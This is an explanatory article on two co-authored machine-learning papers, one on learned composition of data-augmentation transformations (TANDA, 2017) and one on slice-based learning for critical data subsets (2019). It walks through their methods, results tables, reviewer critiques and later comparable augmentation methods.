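# Alex Ratner's co-authored papers on learned data augmentation (2017) and slice-based learning (2019)

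## What problem were the two papers trying to solve?

Alex Ratner is a computer scientist who, while at Stanford University, co-wrote two papers on making better use of training data, the labelled examples from which a machine-learning model learns its task. *Learning to Compose Domain-Specific Transformations for Data Augmentation* (Ratner, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2017) presents a way to enlarge a training set automatically, using small alterations that a user supplies. *Slice-based Learning* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to give a model extra capacity for parts of the data that a user has marked as critical. Both papers came out of Hazy Research, Christopher Ré's group at Stanford, and appeared at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

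Ratner, Henry Ehrenberg, Zeshan Hussain, Jared Dunnmon and Ré wrote the 2017 paper, and asterisks on Ratner's homepage mark him and Ehrenberg as equal contributors. Vincent Chen is first author of the 2019 paper, followed by Sen Wu, Zhenzhen Weng, Ratner and Ré, though Ratner's homepage lists him third, ahead of Weng. The ideas in both papers belong to the teams. Ratner was still a graduate student when the 2017 paper came out, and Lorica (2017), in *Creating large training data sets quickly*, introduced him to podcast listeners as one that June. By September 2019, according to a conference biography, O'Reilly's *Alex Ratner* (2019), he had finished his doctorate under Ré and was leading Snorkel, the group's software project.

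### Too few labels

A classifier takes an input, such as an X-ray image, and assigns it one of a fixed set of labels, such as "normal" or "abnormal". Its output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, which are set during training. Engineers run the classifier on examples whose correct labels they already know and compute a loss, a number that grows as the outputs depart from those labels. They adjust the parameters repeatedly to reduce the average loss, then test the classifier on labelled examples not used in training. A large network trained on few examples can reach a very low loss by memorising them and still do badly on new ones. This is called overfitting, and the simplest remedy is more labelled examples.

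Labelled examples are expensive. Deep learning, which uses many-layered networks that work out their own features from raw data, often needs tens of thousands to millions of them to reach its best performance, according to *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2019). Almost anyone can label a photograph of a cat, but labelling a mammogram takes a radiologist, and the Stanford AI Lab observed in a blog post that radiologists will not work for as little as graduate students do. Labels also go out of date. In an April 2019 talk, *Accelerating Machine Learning with Training Data Management*, Ratner gave the example of X-ray scans labelled "normal" or "abnormal" that someone has to relabel when the task later calls for "urgent", "emergent" and "normal".

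Data augmentation creates more training data from examples that are already labelled. An engineer alters a labelled example in a way that should leave the label true, then adds the altered copy to the training set. For example, a photograph of a plane still shows a plane after it is rotated by five degrees. This alteration encodes human knowledge that small rotations don't change the label. By 2017, nearly everyone in image classification relied on data augmentation. Ratner, Ehrenberg and colleagues checked the ten best published results on CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs in ten classes, and found that all ten used it.

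The hard part is choosing and combining the alterations. Brightening an image and also raising its colour saturation can ruin it, although either change may give a realistic picture when combined with a rotation or a shift. The strength and order of the alterations matter too. Engineers usually applied them in random order, at strengths drawn from hand-tuned ranges. Ratner, Ehrenberg and colleagues set out to automate that tuning.

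### Averages that hide failures

The 2019 paper addresses a different problem, which arises even when labels are plentiful. In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 images from a self-driving car's camera, 950 are ordinary and 50 show cyclists at night. A model gets 98% of the ordinary images right (931) and 60% of the cyclist images right (30). Its overall accuracy is 96.1%, even though it is wrong on two in five of the images where a mistake could kill someone. If it got all 50 of those wrong, its accuracy would still be 93.1%.

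Training does not correct this by itself, because it lowers the average loss over all examples. Fifteen more correct answers would raise the overall score by 1.5 points whether they were on the cyclist images, where accuracy would rise from 60% to 90%, or on the ordinary images, where it would rise from 98% to about 99.6%.

Accuracy is a poor measure when the model is looking for something rare. If the 950 ordinary images contain no cyclists, a detector that never reports a cyclist is right 95% of the time. Both papers give some of their results as an F1 score instead. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct, and recall, the share of true positives that the model finds. The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here on a scale of 0 to 100. The detector that never reports a cyclist has zero recall, so its F1 is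 0. F1 stays close to the lower of the two values, so a precision of 90 and a recall of 50 give 64.3, while an ordinary average would give 70.

Chen and colleagues produced the effect with a simple artificial dataset. Its points lie on a plane, and each belongs to one of two classes. A straight line separates more than 95% of them, but the researchers bent the class boundary at two places along that line. An ordinary neural network learned the straight line and scored 96.56 F1 overall, but only 52.94 and 68.75 in the two bent regions. The researchers designed the dataset to cause this failure, so the scores can't be used to estimate how common it is in practice.

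Ratner and his co-authors call this kind of region a slice, meaning a subset of the data that matters to the application, that a practitioner has identified in code, and on which the practitioner wants the model to do better. A subpopulation is any distinct part of the data, whether or not anyone has named it or could detect it. Images of night-time cyclists, for example, are a subpopulation of road images, but they become a slice only when a developer writes a rule to identify them. The 2019 method can't be applied to them without that rule.

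Chen and colleagues argue that training and running a separate large model for each slice would be impractical, because engineers in industry commonly introduce hundreds of slices. Methods that need less computation often raise the score on one slice but lower the overall score. Chen and colleagues wanted to improve performance on the slices without reducing it elsewhere, and to add few parameters.

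### Short programs with errors in them

The two papers address different problems, a shortage of labels and a misleading average, but their remedies take the same form. In both, someone who knows the field writes short programs about the data. These programs don't have to be right every time, and the learning system has to make up for their errors.

The group had been working this way for some years under the name weak supervision, which means training a model on cheap, imperfect signals instead of hand-made labels. The signals can be rules of thumb, existing databases, crowd workers' answers or the output of an older classifier. Ratner's April 2019 talk gives an example of an imperfect rule, which searches a radiologist's written report for a word beginning with "pneumo" and labels the scan abnormal if it finds one. The rule works on a report that lists a pneumothorax (air trapped between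 the lung and the chest wall) but fails on one that reads "No focal consolidation or pneumothorax".

One such rule is not much use alone, but several can be checked against each other. Snorkel runs all of them over unlabelled data and estimates each one's accuracy from how they agree and disagree, without any correct labels to compare against. It then produces probabilities instead of firm labels, and the final classifier trains on those. Ratner's slides illustrate why weighting matters with one source that labels a million examples at 60% accuracy and another that labels ten thousand at 90%. Using the better source wherever it exists and the worse one everywhere else yields a training set that is 60.3% accurate, because the better source provides so few labels. A system that tracks where each label came from can give the better ones more weight.

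The two papers applied this attitude to other kinds of program. In the 2017 paper, the programs were transformation functions, which each change an example slightly. A bad one ruins the image, and the method learns which sequences of changes keep the results looking like real data. In the 2019 paper, they were slicing functions, which each mark whether an example belongs to a slice. Chen and colleagues imagine a developer who reviews a detector's mistakes and finds that it does badly at night and on cyclists. The developer writes one function that labels an image "night" if its pixels are dark enough and another that runs an existing bicycle detector. The first function would presumably also label a tunnel at noon as night. The model learns to estimate which examples belong to each slice, so the finished system can run without either function.

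By the middle of 2019 Snorkel, an open-source library, covered all three kinds of program, but it had started with a narrower scope. Stanford DAWN's *Snorkel and The Dawn of Weakly Supervised Machine Learning* (2017) presents a system built around labelling functions. In April 2019, Ratner's slides still showed the augmentation work as a separate system, TANDA (Transformation Adversarial Networks for Data Augmentations), beside Snorkel and a third system for learning several tasks at once. The slides did not include slicing. PLDI's *Building Training Sets with Snorkel* (2019), the abstract for a talk at the programming-languages conference on 22 June, lists labelling, transformation and slicing functions as three operators of one framework and describes them as "noisy operators over training data". The three-part scheme is therefore partly hindsight when applied to the 2017 augmentation paper.

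A 2019 post by the Stanford AI Lab illustrates all three on a single task, Words in Context, which is to decide whether a word shared by two sentences has the same sense in both. The code and the sentences are in *Snorkel*, the slides of a July 2019 talk (Ratner, 2019). In one pair, "He felt a stream of air" and "The hose ejected a stream of water", "stream" has the same sense. The other pair uses "invite" in two different senses, with someone inviting a guest to dinner on Sunday night and some organisers inviting submissions of papers.

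The labelling function checks whether the word appears in the same three-word sequence, or trigram, in both sentences. "A stream of" occurs in both, so the function returns "same sense". It finds no match for "invite", so it returns no label. This rule of thumb is decent, but it would go wrong on "by the bank" if one sentence were about a river and the other about a mortgage. The transformation function replaces "Sunday" with each of the other days of the week. This turns one dinner invitation into seven, all with the original label, because the day doesn't affect what "invite" means.

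The slicing function checks whether the word is a noun in both sentences and, if so, marks the pair as part of a noun slice, without changing the sentences or their labels. In the Stanford post's hypothetical example, an engineer looking through the model's errors has found that it does worse on nouns than on verbs. The marks let the model use a slightly different internal representation for pairs it classifies as nouns.

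### Ratner's case for working on the data

The software reflected a view that effort in machine learning should go into training data. Ratner's homepage calls creating and managing training sets "one of the key bottlenecks" in building machine learning systems. In *The Role of Massively Multi-Task and Weak Supervision in Software 2.0* (2019), Ratner, Hancock and Ré argued that model designs were becoming commodities that work fairly well on new problems out of the box, and that labelling data could become the main way developers program a learning system. Ratner told audiences in April and July 2019 that "training data is the key ingredient in ML". Snorkel AI, which spun out of the Stanford AI Lab in 2019, gives much the same claim as a founding premise of the company in *Putting Data First in ML Development* (2020).

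Ratner's main example in the talks was chest X-ray triage, where a classifier flags abnormal scans so that a hospital short of resources can deal with those first. The classifier's score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which equals the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen abnormal scan above a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing would score 50 points and a perfect ranking 100. The choice of model changed the score by about 1 point, the size of the training set by about 9, and its quality by about 8. Building the training set had taken eight months, and developing the model two or three days.

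These figures are suggestive, but less clear-cut than they look. Ratner's slides don't give the two training set sizes behind the nine-point difference, and starting from a small enough set can make size look decisive. The 1-point figure for model choice likewise depends on which models are compared. Later slides by Ré, on Stanford University's website, list four models with test accuracies from 0.87 to 0.91 and give 2 to 3 points as the usual difference between models. That is more than 1 point, but accuracy is a different measure from AUC, so the two sets of numbers need not agree.

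*Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks* offers outside support for the main claim. It compared several networks trained on about 8,500 X-rays and found that the choice among them made little difference overall. It also found that a network did better if it had first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs. It cites a similar result from Dunnmon and colleagues, whose X-ray work Ratner's slides also cite. Their AUC was 0.94 with ImageNet training and 0.90 without it. In Ratner's terms, it is hard to say whether that 0.04 gain comes from the model or the data, because an engineer gets it by choosing a different starting model, but that model is better because it has already trained on a lot of data that other people labelled.

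Both talks also need a correction to the average gain of 13.4 accuracy points that Ratner credited to augmentation. The average covers four models, not the "top ten CIFAR-100 models" he cited (CIFAR-100 is the hundred-class companion of CIFAR-10). The figure comes from Ratner, Ehrenberg and colleagues' survey of published results, which gives error rates both with and without augmentation for only four of its ten CIFAR-100 models. Three of those four are versions of the same network design, ResNet.

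## How does the 2017 method learn to combine transformations, and how well does it work?

TANDA, the 2017 method, first trains a model called the generator on unlabelled data to combine the user's transformation functions into sequences. It then applies those sequences to labelled examples and trains an ordinary classifier, the end model, on the transformed examples.

### Small steps and a weak assumption

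Each function makes only a small change, so the choice of sequence determines how strong a change is as well as when it happens. Three 5-degree rotations in a row, for example, make a 15-degree rotation. For CIFAR-10, Ratner and colleagues list 33 functions, including four rotations, four zooms and four hue shifts. They used sequences of ten, which allows about 1.5 quadrillion possible sequences. The system treats the functions as black boxes and uses only their outputs, so a user can write them in any language, and a function can give a different result each time it runs.

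Earlier methods assumed that every transformation leaves the label correct. Ratner and colleagues thought this unrealistic and made a weaker assumption. If y(x) is the correct label of an example x, and h is a sequence of transformations, then y(h(x)) is either y(x) or the null class, which covers anything that no longer resembles real data. Under this assumption, a transformed photograph of a plane may still show a plane or become unrecognizable, but it won't show a car. To demonstrate this, they took several CIFAR-10 photographs and searched at random for the sequence that best turned each one into another class, according to a trained classifier. The results rarely resembled the target class, and many no longer looked like normal images.

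If transformations can fail only by producing unrealistic data, the generator can be trained without labels, because unlabelled examples are enough to learn the difference between unrealistic and real data.

The assumption fails when a transformation produces a realistic example of a different class. A handwritten 6 rotated by 180 degrees looks like a real 9, so it passes a test of realism, and the end model then trains on a 9 labelled "6". The experiments on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, used rotations of at most 10 degrees and sequences of ten steps, so no digit could turn by more than 100 degrees. The researchers also excluded horizontal flips for digits and brightness changes for mammograms, because these could change the correct label. The experiments therefore never tested the method on the kind of error it can't detect, and users still have to exclude such transformations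 themselves.

### Training the generator

The generator trains against a second network, the discriminator, in an arrangement known as a generative adversarial network (GAN). The discriminator, D, gives each example a score between 0 and 1, and a high score means that the example looks real. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the following quantity and the generator to lower it:

average of log(1 − D(transformed example)) + average of log D(real example)

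Only the left-hand term depends on the generator. That term falls as the scores of transformed examples rise, so the generator does better by choosing sequences whose results pass for real data.

Neural networks normally learn by calculating how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. This calculation can't pass through black-box transformations, so Ratner and colleagues used a policy gradient, a technique from reinforcement learning. The generator tries sequences of transformations, and each choice becomes more or less likely depending on how the result scored.

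The score for a single step is the change it causes in log(1 − D). Suppose the discriminator gives an image 0.9, then 0.8 after a rotation and 0.3 after a strong swirl. Then log(1 − D) goes from −2.30 to −1.61 to −0.36, rising by 0.69 and then by 1.25. The researchers call these differences "incremental rewards", but the generator minimises them, so a rise counts as a penalty. The swirl's penalty is 1.25. The rotation's penalty is 0.69 plus some of the swirl's 1.25, since an early step can set up a later failure. The update then subtracts the average penalty at that position in the sequence, measured over a batch of 32 examples with five sequences each, so choices that did better than average become more likely and worse ones less likely.

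A generator could score well on realism with transformations that cancel out, for example by rotating an image left and then right again. To discourage this, the researchers added a diversity term, α/J, where J is the average distance between an example and its transformed copy and α sets the term's weight. This penalty is large when the copies barely differ from the originals. The generated sequences were still much less varied than random ones. On CIFAR-10, they contained 37% of the possible short runs of functions, compared with 98% for random sequences.

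Ratner and colleagues tried two generators. The first, which they call the mean field model, learns a single probability for each function and draws every step independently. It can learn that swirls should be rare, but not that brightening is harmful only when combined with a boost in saturation. The second is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network for sequences, which chooses each step based on the steps before it. Neither generator takes the image as input, so dark and bright photographs get sequences from the same distribution.

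The researchers did use labels to choose among trained generators. They augmented an end model's training data with each generator, then checked that model on a labelled validation set. For MNIST, this set held 5,000 images, while the smallest training set in the experiments had about 600. Someone with only 600 labels in total could not have tuned the method this way.

### Results on four tasks

The main comparison is with random composition, which applies the same functions in random sequences. "Basic" augmentation means random crops for the image tasks and duplicated examples of the rarer class for the text task. Scores are accuracies in per cent, except the ACE scores, which are F1.

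| Task | Share of labels used | No augmentation | Basic | Random composition | TANDA, independent | TANDA, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 90.2 | 95.3 | 95.9 | 96.5 | 96.7 |
| MNIST | 10% | 97.3 | 98.7 | 99.0 | 99.2 | 99.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 66.0 | 73.1 | 77.5 | 79.8 | 81.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 87.8 | 91.9 | 92.3 | 94.4 | 94.0 |
| ACE | 100% | 62.7 | 59.9 | 62.8 | 62.9 | 64.2 |
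| Mammograms, standard functions | 10% | 57.6 | 58.8 | 59.3 | 58.2 | 61.0 |
| Mammograms, with tumour transplants | 10% | 57.6 | 58.8 | 53.7 | 59.9 | 62.7 |

The strongest evidence comes from CIFAR-10, where the LSTM generator beat random composition by 4.0 points with a tenth of the labels. The gain is unlikely to be luck, because when the researchers repeated the LSTM run on ten separate subsets of the labels, the average was 81.47 with a spread of only 0.46. However, random composition may have been at some disadvantage because the researchers fixed the sequence length at ten for this task. In an earlier calibration run, random composition did best with short sequences, while the learned generators improved with longer ones.

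ACE is a collection of news text, and the task was to decide whether a sentence implies that a person works for an organisation. The nine transformation functions replaced a noun, verb or adjective with a word drawn from a simple language model. Each function handled one part of speech in one of three positions relative to the person's and organisation's names. The LSTM reached 64.2 F1, compared with 62.8 for random composition, which barely improved on no augmentation.

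The mammogram task was to tell benign tumours from malignant ones. The two classes are equal in size, so guessing would score about 50. Working with radiologists, the researchers wrote functions that cut out a tumour, shift or rotate it, and blend it into an image of normal tissue. Adding these to the standard functions lowered the score for random composition from 59.3 to 53.7, which was worse than using no augmentation. Ratner and colleagues attribute this to bad combinations. The transplants rely on matching brightness gradients where the tumour meets the new tissue, and a zoom or rotation in the same sequence can spoil the result. The LSTM generator learned to avoid such combinations and scored 62.7.

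The paper's headline gain of 3.4 points on mammograms compares this 62.7, achieved with transplants, to the 59.3 that random composition achieved without them. When both methods use the same functions, the gain is 1.7 points without transplants and 9.0 with them. All of these figures are uncertain, because a tenth of the dataset is only about 150 labelled images and the paper doesn't report how much the scores varied. When Ratner and others later trained a simpler classifier on the same collection, the standard deviation of its accuracy across trials was 3 to 7 points.

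### What the reviewers questioned

The published NeurIPS reviews of the paper by Ratner and colleagues were favourable overall, but two of the three reviewers doubted that TANDA beat its closest rivals, GANs that generate whole images as extra training data. The best of these, SS-GAN, scored 81.37 on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels. One reviewer pointed out that TANDA's score at the time, 81.32, had used about 5,000. In the published version, both use 4,000 labels and TANDA scores 81.47. The two are effectively tied, although TANDA's results varied much less from one subset to another (0.46 against 2.32).

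The same reviewer noted that TANDA's end model was a ResNet while SS-GAN used a plainer convolutional network, so some of TANDA's score could come from the better classifier. The final paper keeps this mismatch, but it doesn't affect the comparison with random composition, where both methods used the same 56-layer ResNet.

Two reviewers also asked whether the method would help when every label was available. The researchers added a run on all of CIFAR-10, where the independent generator reached 94.4% accuracy and the LSTM 94.0%, compared with 92.3% for random composition. The gain was about half as large as with a tenth of the labels, and modelling the order of the steps brought no benefit.

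The 2017 paper also suggests penalising the classifier for giving different outputs on an image and its transformed copy. Its image experiments include this penalty, and an appendix reports the effect. On CIFAR-10 validation data, the penalty raised accuracy from 77.4 to 77.5 with random composition and from 80.4 to 81.6 with the LSTM version of TANDA. This widened TANDA's lead from 3.0 points to 4.1, so about a quarter of the final lead depended on a change to the classifier's training that is separate from the choice of sequences. The penalty probably helps TANDA more because its copies are better, since a classifier gains little from being forced to treat a photograph and a ruined copy alike.

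### Two tests of robustness

To test what happens when a user supplies a bad function, Ratner and colleagues added two shears to the MNIST list that were so strong they turned almost every digit into garbage. The independent generator, trained with this list, learned to almost never apply them. On their conference poster, they concluded that "the user does not need to be perfect!" That is fair for functions that ruin an image, which the discriminator is there to catch, but it doesn't extend to functions that change the label and leave the image realistic.

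The other test, in an appendix, measured the finished classifiers' accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images altered with one kind of change at a time (rotation, zoom, shear or hue shift). The classifier trained with TANDA was generally the most accurate on the altered images, but the one trained with random composition lost the least accuracy relative to its own score on unaltered images, particularly under large changes. The researchers attribute this to TANDA having learned to avoid large changes, so that its classifier saw few of them in training. An engineer who expects heavily distorted inputs might therefore want less realistic training data than TANDA produces.

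### Realism and accuracy

TANDA trains its generator to produce realistic examples, on the assumption that these will improve the classifier. *AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) optimizes the classifier's accuracy directly. It proposes an augmentation policy, trains a small network with it, and uses that network's accuracy on held-out labelled images as the reward. A policy that turned 6s into 9s would lower this accuracy, so the search can detect this error, which TANDA misses. The search also adapts the policy to the data. Its policies often inverted the colours in photographs of house numbers, which leaves a digit readable, but almost never did so on CIFAR-10.

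AutoAugment's search needed a lot of computation, with about 15,000 policies per dataset and 5,000 GPU hours for CIFAR-10. Cubuk and colleagues reported that AutoAugment cut a 56-layer ResNet's error on CIFAR-10 from 6.6% to 3.6%, and compared this with TANDA's cut from 7.7% to 5.6%. Although the networks are the same size, their baseline errors differ, so the comparison is rough. The gap in final error is still large.

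A theory paper that Ratner co-authored helps to explain why realism is an incomplete target. Dao, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation*, studied classifiers that turn an input x into a list of features φ(x) and predict from a weighted sum of them, w·φ(x). Augmentation replaces the loss on x with the average loss over its transformed copies t. For small transformations, that average is approximately

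loss at w·ψ(x) + ½ × (curvature of the loss) × (variance of w·φ(t))

where ψ(x) is the average of the copies' features. Suppose the correct output is 2 and two copies of an example produce 1 and 3. With squared error, each copy has a loss of 1, so the average loss is 1. In the formula, the average output is 2, which has no loss. The variance is 1 and the curvature of squared error is 2, so the other term supplies the whole loss of 1.

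The formula separates two effects. Averaging the features makes the classifier less sensitive to the transformation. The variance term penalises weights that give different outputs for different copies of the same example, which limits the model's complexity and so reduces overfitting. Copies identical to the original would produce neither effect, and TANDA's diversity term guards against them. The derivation doesn't hold exactly for neural networks. In a test with a small network on CIFAR-10, averaging alone gave almost the same model as no augmentation, so Dao and colleagues suggested that the variance penalty may matter more there.

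They also proposed a check that an engineer can run before training. It averages each example's features over its transformed copies, then measures whether examples with the same label have similar averages, so it uses labels, unlike TANDA's discriminator. On MNIST, the check scored rotations favourably and flagged flips as harmful.

Later experiments support the view that realism is only part of what makes augmented data useful. *Affinity and Diversity* (2020) measured how close augmented data stayed to the original data and how varied it was. Neither measure predicted test accuracy by itself, but the two together predicted it much better. TANDA's objective has a term for each property, although its final sequences were far less varied than random ones. A later method from the group, described by the Stanford AI Lab, moves further away from realism as a goal. It draws transformations at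 random and trains on the transformed copies for which the classifier's current loss is highest.

### How much search is needed?

AutoAugment's own tests suggested early on that random choices might do nearly as well as learned ones. With a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, the learned policy had an error of 2.6%, and fully random policies averaged 3.1%. *RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) then reduced the search to two numbers, the number of operations to apply to each image and a single strength for all of them. It picks the operations at random from a list of 14. With the same kind of network on CIFAR-10, RandAugment reached 97.3% accuracy and AutoAugment 97.4%. On ImageNet with a 50-layer ResNet, both reached 77.6%.

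*TrivialAugment* (Müller and Hutter, 2021) removed the search. It applies one random operation to each image at a random strength. It scored 97.46% on CIFAR-10 and 78.07% on ImageNet, level with or slightly above the methods that search. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, the best of all 90 settings of RandAugment's two numbers reached 96.42%, while TrivialAugment reached 96.62% with a single training run.

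For standard image classification, then, little or no search is enough. This weakens the practical case for TANDA on CIFAR-10, but not necessarily on other tasks. Someone still has to choose the operations, and when Müller and Hutter added blurs and flips to the list, accuracy on house numbers fell from 98.04% to 97.63%. Their method also failed to work for object detection without tuning. Learning may matter more when labels are scarce. Learning how often to use each operation raised RandAugment's accuracy from 86.8% to 87.4% with 4,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with a gain of 0.1 points on the full dataset. Neither group tried anything like the tumour transplants, where random sequences substantially hurt performance. Applying one operation at a time would avoid bad combinations, but no experiment in these papers tested whether it would match TANDA's score on the mammograms.

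Researchers still compare new methods with these simple ones. *Sample-aware RandAugment* (2025) adjusts the augmentation to the difficulty of each image, without a search, and reached 78.31% accuracy on ImageNet with a 50-layer ResNet. *Ctrl-A* (Christensen, Bench and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the strength of each operation during training, according to how much it lowers accuracy on validation images. On the usual CIFAR-10 test it scored 97.53%, about the same as TrivialAugment's 97.60%. With longer training and without Cutout, a standard extra step that blanks out a square of each image, *Ctrl-A* was slightly ahead, at 98.20% to 97.89%.

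In *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search*, Shrestha, Timofte and Ignatov (2026) had language models write the transformation programs, a step that TANDA left to the user. After 20 epochs of training, the best of these programs reached 88.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 81.2% for the best program from a search over 6,000 random combinations and 80.4% for TrivialAugment. On CIFAR-100, the winning program came from a batch of just ten. The fixed methods ran at default settings, and training for only 20 epochs tends to put strong augmentation at a disadvantage.

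The random search was also at a disadvantage because Shrestha and colleagues picked candidates by their accuracy after one epoch, which on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 had almost no correlation with accuracy after 20. Picking the top few of 6,000 programs this way mostly selects ones whose early accuracy is misleadingly high, and this problem is much smaller when picking from ten. The language models may therefore have done better partly because they produced fewer candidates. Retraining a small random sample of the 6,000 would have tested this, but the researchers did not do so.

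## How does slice-based learning improve a model on critical subsets, and how well does it work?

Slice-based learning, the 2019 method, adds parts to the network so that each slice has some parameters of its own. It leaves the training data unchanged, unlike TANDA, which changes the data but not the classifier's design.

### From a night-time frame to a prediction

Chen and colleagues imagine a developer whose classifier has to decide whether a frame from a car's camera contains a cyclist. The developer has written one slicing function for night-time images and another for images with a bicycle. The method also adds a "base slice" that contains every frame.

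A frame then passes through six components:

1. The backbone, an ordinary image network, turns the frame into a list of features, z.
2. A slice indicator head for each slice computes a score, q, from z. A high q means that the frame probably belongs to the slice.
3. A linear map for each slice turns z into a slice expert representation, r, a version of the features adapted to that slice.
4. A slice prediction head, which all the slices share, turns each r into a score, p. The sign of p gives the answer (cyclist or no cyclist), and its distance from zero gives the confidence.
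5. An attention step gives each slice a weight and adds the expert representations together in those proportions.
6. The final prediction head turns this weighted sum into the model's answer.

The attention weights come from the formula

weights = softmax(Q + |P|)

where Q lists the indicator scores and |P| lists the confidences. Softmax raises e to the power of each number and divides by the total, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. Here is a made-up night-time frame:

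| Slice | Indicator score | Confidence | Sum | e to that power | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 33.1 | 0.57 |
| Cyclist | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| Base | 3 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 24.5 | 0.42 |

The final head therefore relies mostly on the night features, but also draws heavily on the general ones. The indicator scores alone would have given the night slice a weight of 0.27 and the base slice 0.72. The night expert's confidence doubled the night slice's weight. This helps if the expert is right, but a confidently wrong expert gains weight in the same way. The indicator scores limit that risk on frames outside an expert's slice.

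### Three losses

Training minimises the sum of three losses. Each uses cross-entropy (CE), which is small when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. Below, y is the frame's true label, and λ is 1 if the slicing function marks the frame and 0 otherwise.

- Indicator loss: the sum over slices of CE(q, λ). This trains each indicator head to reproduce its slicing function's output.
- Slice prediction loss: the sum over slices of λ × CE(p, y). Multiplying by λ removes every frame outside the slice, so each expert learns the cyclist task from its own slice only. All the experts share one prediction head, so they can differ only in their representations.
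- Final loss: CE(final prediction, y), over all frames.

The slicing functions appear only in the first two losses, so the finished system can run without them. This helps when a function is too slow to run in a moving car or needs private metadata that the finished system can't access.

### Rival methods and their size

Chen and colleagues compared their method with an ordinary network and three ways of treating slices separately. A mixture of experts trains one network for each slice and another to combine their predictions. Shared-parameter task heads use one backbone with a separate prediction head for each slice, but do not combine the heads. The hand-tuned version uses the same heads and multiplies the loss by 2, 20, 50 or 100 on slices where the ordinary network scores at least 5 F1 points below its overall score.

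A mixture of experts needs another full network for every slice. The other methods add far fewer parameters, although the paper's figures for the increase conflict. The text gives 7% per slice for BERT, a widely used language model, which would come to 77% for a task with 11 slicing functions, but the results table lists a total of 12% for such a task. The smaller total looks right, because BERT's base version has 110 million parameters and represents a text with 768 numbers, so a 768-by-768 map adds about 0.6 million parameters, or 0.5%, per slice.

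The first test used the artificial dataset with two bends in its class boundary, on which the ordinary network had failed. The scores are F1:

| Method | Overall | First bend | Second bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 96.56 | 52.94 | 68.75 |
| Shared-parameter heads | 96.72 | 50.00 | 75.00 |
| Mixture of experts | 98.48 | 88.24 | 87.50 |
| Slice-based learning | 97.92 | 91.18 | 81.25 |

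Slice-based learning performed nearly as well as the mixture of experts with about half as many parameters. It gained 38.2 points over the ordinary network on the first bend and 12.5 on the second, an average of 25.4. Chen and colleagues mistakenly report the average as 38.2. Slice-based learning trailed the mixture of experts by 6.25 points on the second bend but was ahead on the first, so it trailed by only 1.7 on average. Chen and colleagues give that average as 6.25, which makes their method look worse than it was.

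### What the reviewers asked for

All three NeurIPS reviewers supported accepting the paper by Chen and colleagues, and the meta-review called it "a clear accept". The reviewers' doubts still led to two useful additions.

A reviewer of Chen and colleagues' paper complained that it named noisy slicing functions as a main challenge but didn't test them. The published version tests them on artificial data. With 40% noise, the indicator head gave low scores to the wrongly marked points. With 80% noise, it gave all points similar scores, in effect ignoring the function. This is encouraging, but the reviewer had asked how noise changed the model's performance, and the figure shows only the indicator's output.

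Another reviewer called the architecture "a bit of black magic" and asked whether every part was necessary. Chen and colleagues responded by testing four versions of the attention step on a second artificial dataset, which contained four slices. Overall F1 was 77.1 with equal weights, 78.1 with indicator scores alone, 79.3 with confidences alone, and 82.7 with both. Using both also gave the best results on three slices, but on the fourth it scored 66.7, the lowest of the four versions, while indicator scores alone and confidences alone each scored 78.6. That result is hard to reconcile with the description of the version using both as performing "most consistently on slices".

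The reviewer who asked about the architecture also asked why the three losses should count equally, and the final paper still adds them without weights. It also omits the suggested comparison with a model that takes the slicing functions' outputs directly as input. A third reviewer found the design very similar to a mixture of experts built on shared features. This seems fair, and it means the novelty is mainly in the programming interface and the saving in parameters.

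### Grammar, inference and cyclists

The main experiments used three datasets, for predicting whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) and whether a video frame shows a cyclist (CyDet). For the language tasks, Chen and colleagues based most of their slices on other researchers' error analysis, using functions that detect features such as negation, comparatives or repeated articles. For CyDet, they based slices on objects that a detector found in the frame, such as buses and benches.

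RTE and CyDet scores are F1 scores. CoLA scores are Matthews correlations, which compare predicted with true labels on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Each overall score is an average of five runs, shown with the standard deviation. The other columns give the average and largest gains across slices, compared with the ordinary network.

| Method | CoLA overall | CoLA slices | RTE overall | RTE slices | CyDet overall | CyDet slices |
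|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 57.8 ± 1.3 | – | 67.0 ± 1.6 | – | 39.4 ± 5.4 | – |
| Shared-parameter heads | 57.4 ± 2.1 | 1.1 (sign missing), +12.7 | 67.9 ± 1.8 | +2.9, +12.7 | 37.4 ± 3.6 | −0.7, +6.3 |
| Hand-tuned weights | 57.9 ± 1.2 | +0.4, +6.3 | 69.4 ± 1.8 | +4.2, +10.7 | 36.9 ± 4.2 | −1.7, +6.3 |
| Mixture of experts | 57.2 ± 0.9 | +1.3, +20.0 | 69.2 ± 1.5 | +3.9, +10.9 | out of memory | – |
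| Slice-based learning | 58.3 ± 0.7 | +2.5, +19.0 | 69.5 ± 0.8 | +4.6, +10.9 | 40.9 ± 3.9 | +2.3, +15.6 |

The abstract reports improvements of up to 19.0 F1 on slices and 4.6 F1 overall. Neither claim matches the table, whose figures are the same in the preprint and the conference version by Chen and colleagues. The 4.6 is RTE's average gain across slices, while its overall score rose by 2.5. The 19.0 comes from CoLA, so it is a gain in Matthews correlation, not F1. The largest F1 gain on any slice in the table is 15.6. The introduction also reports an overall gain of 2.3 points for CyDet, but that is the average across slices, and the overall gain was 1.5.

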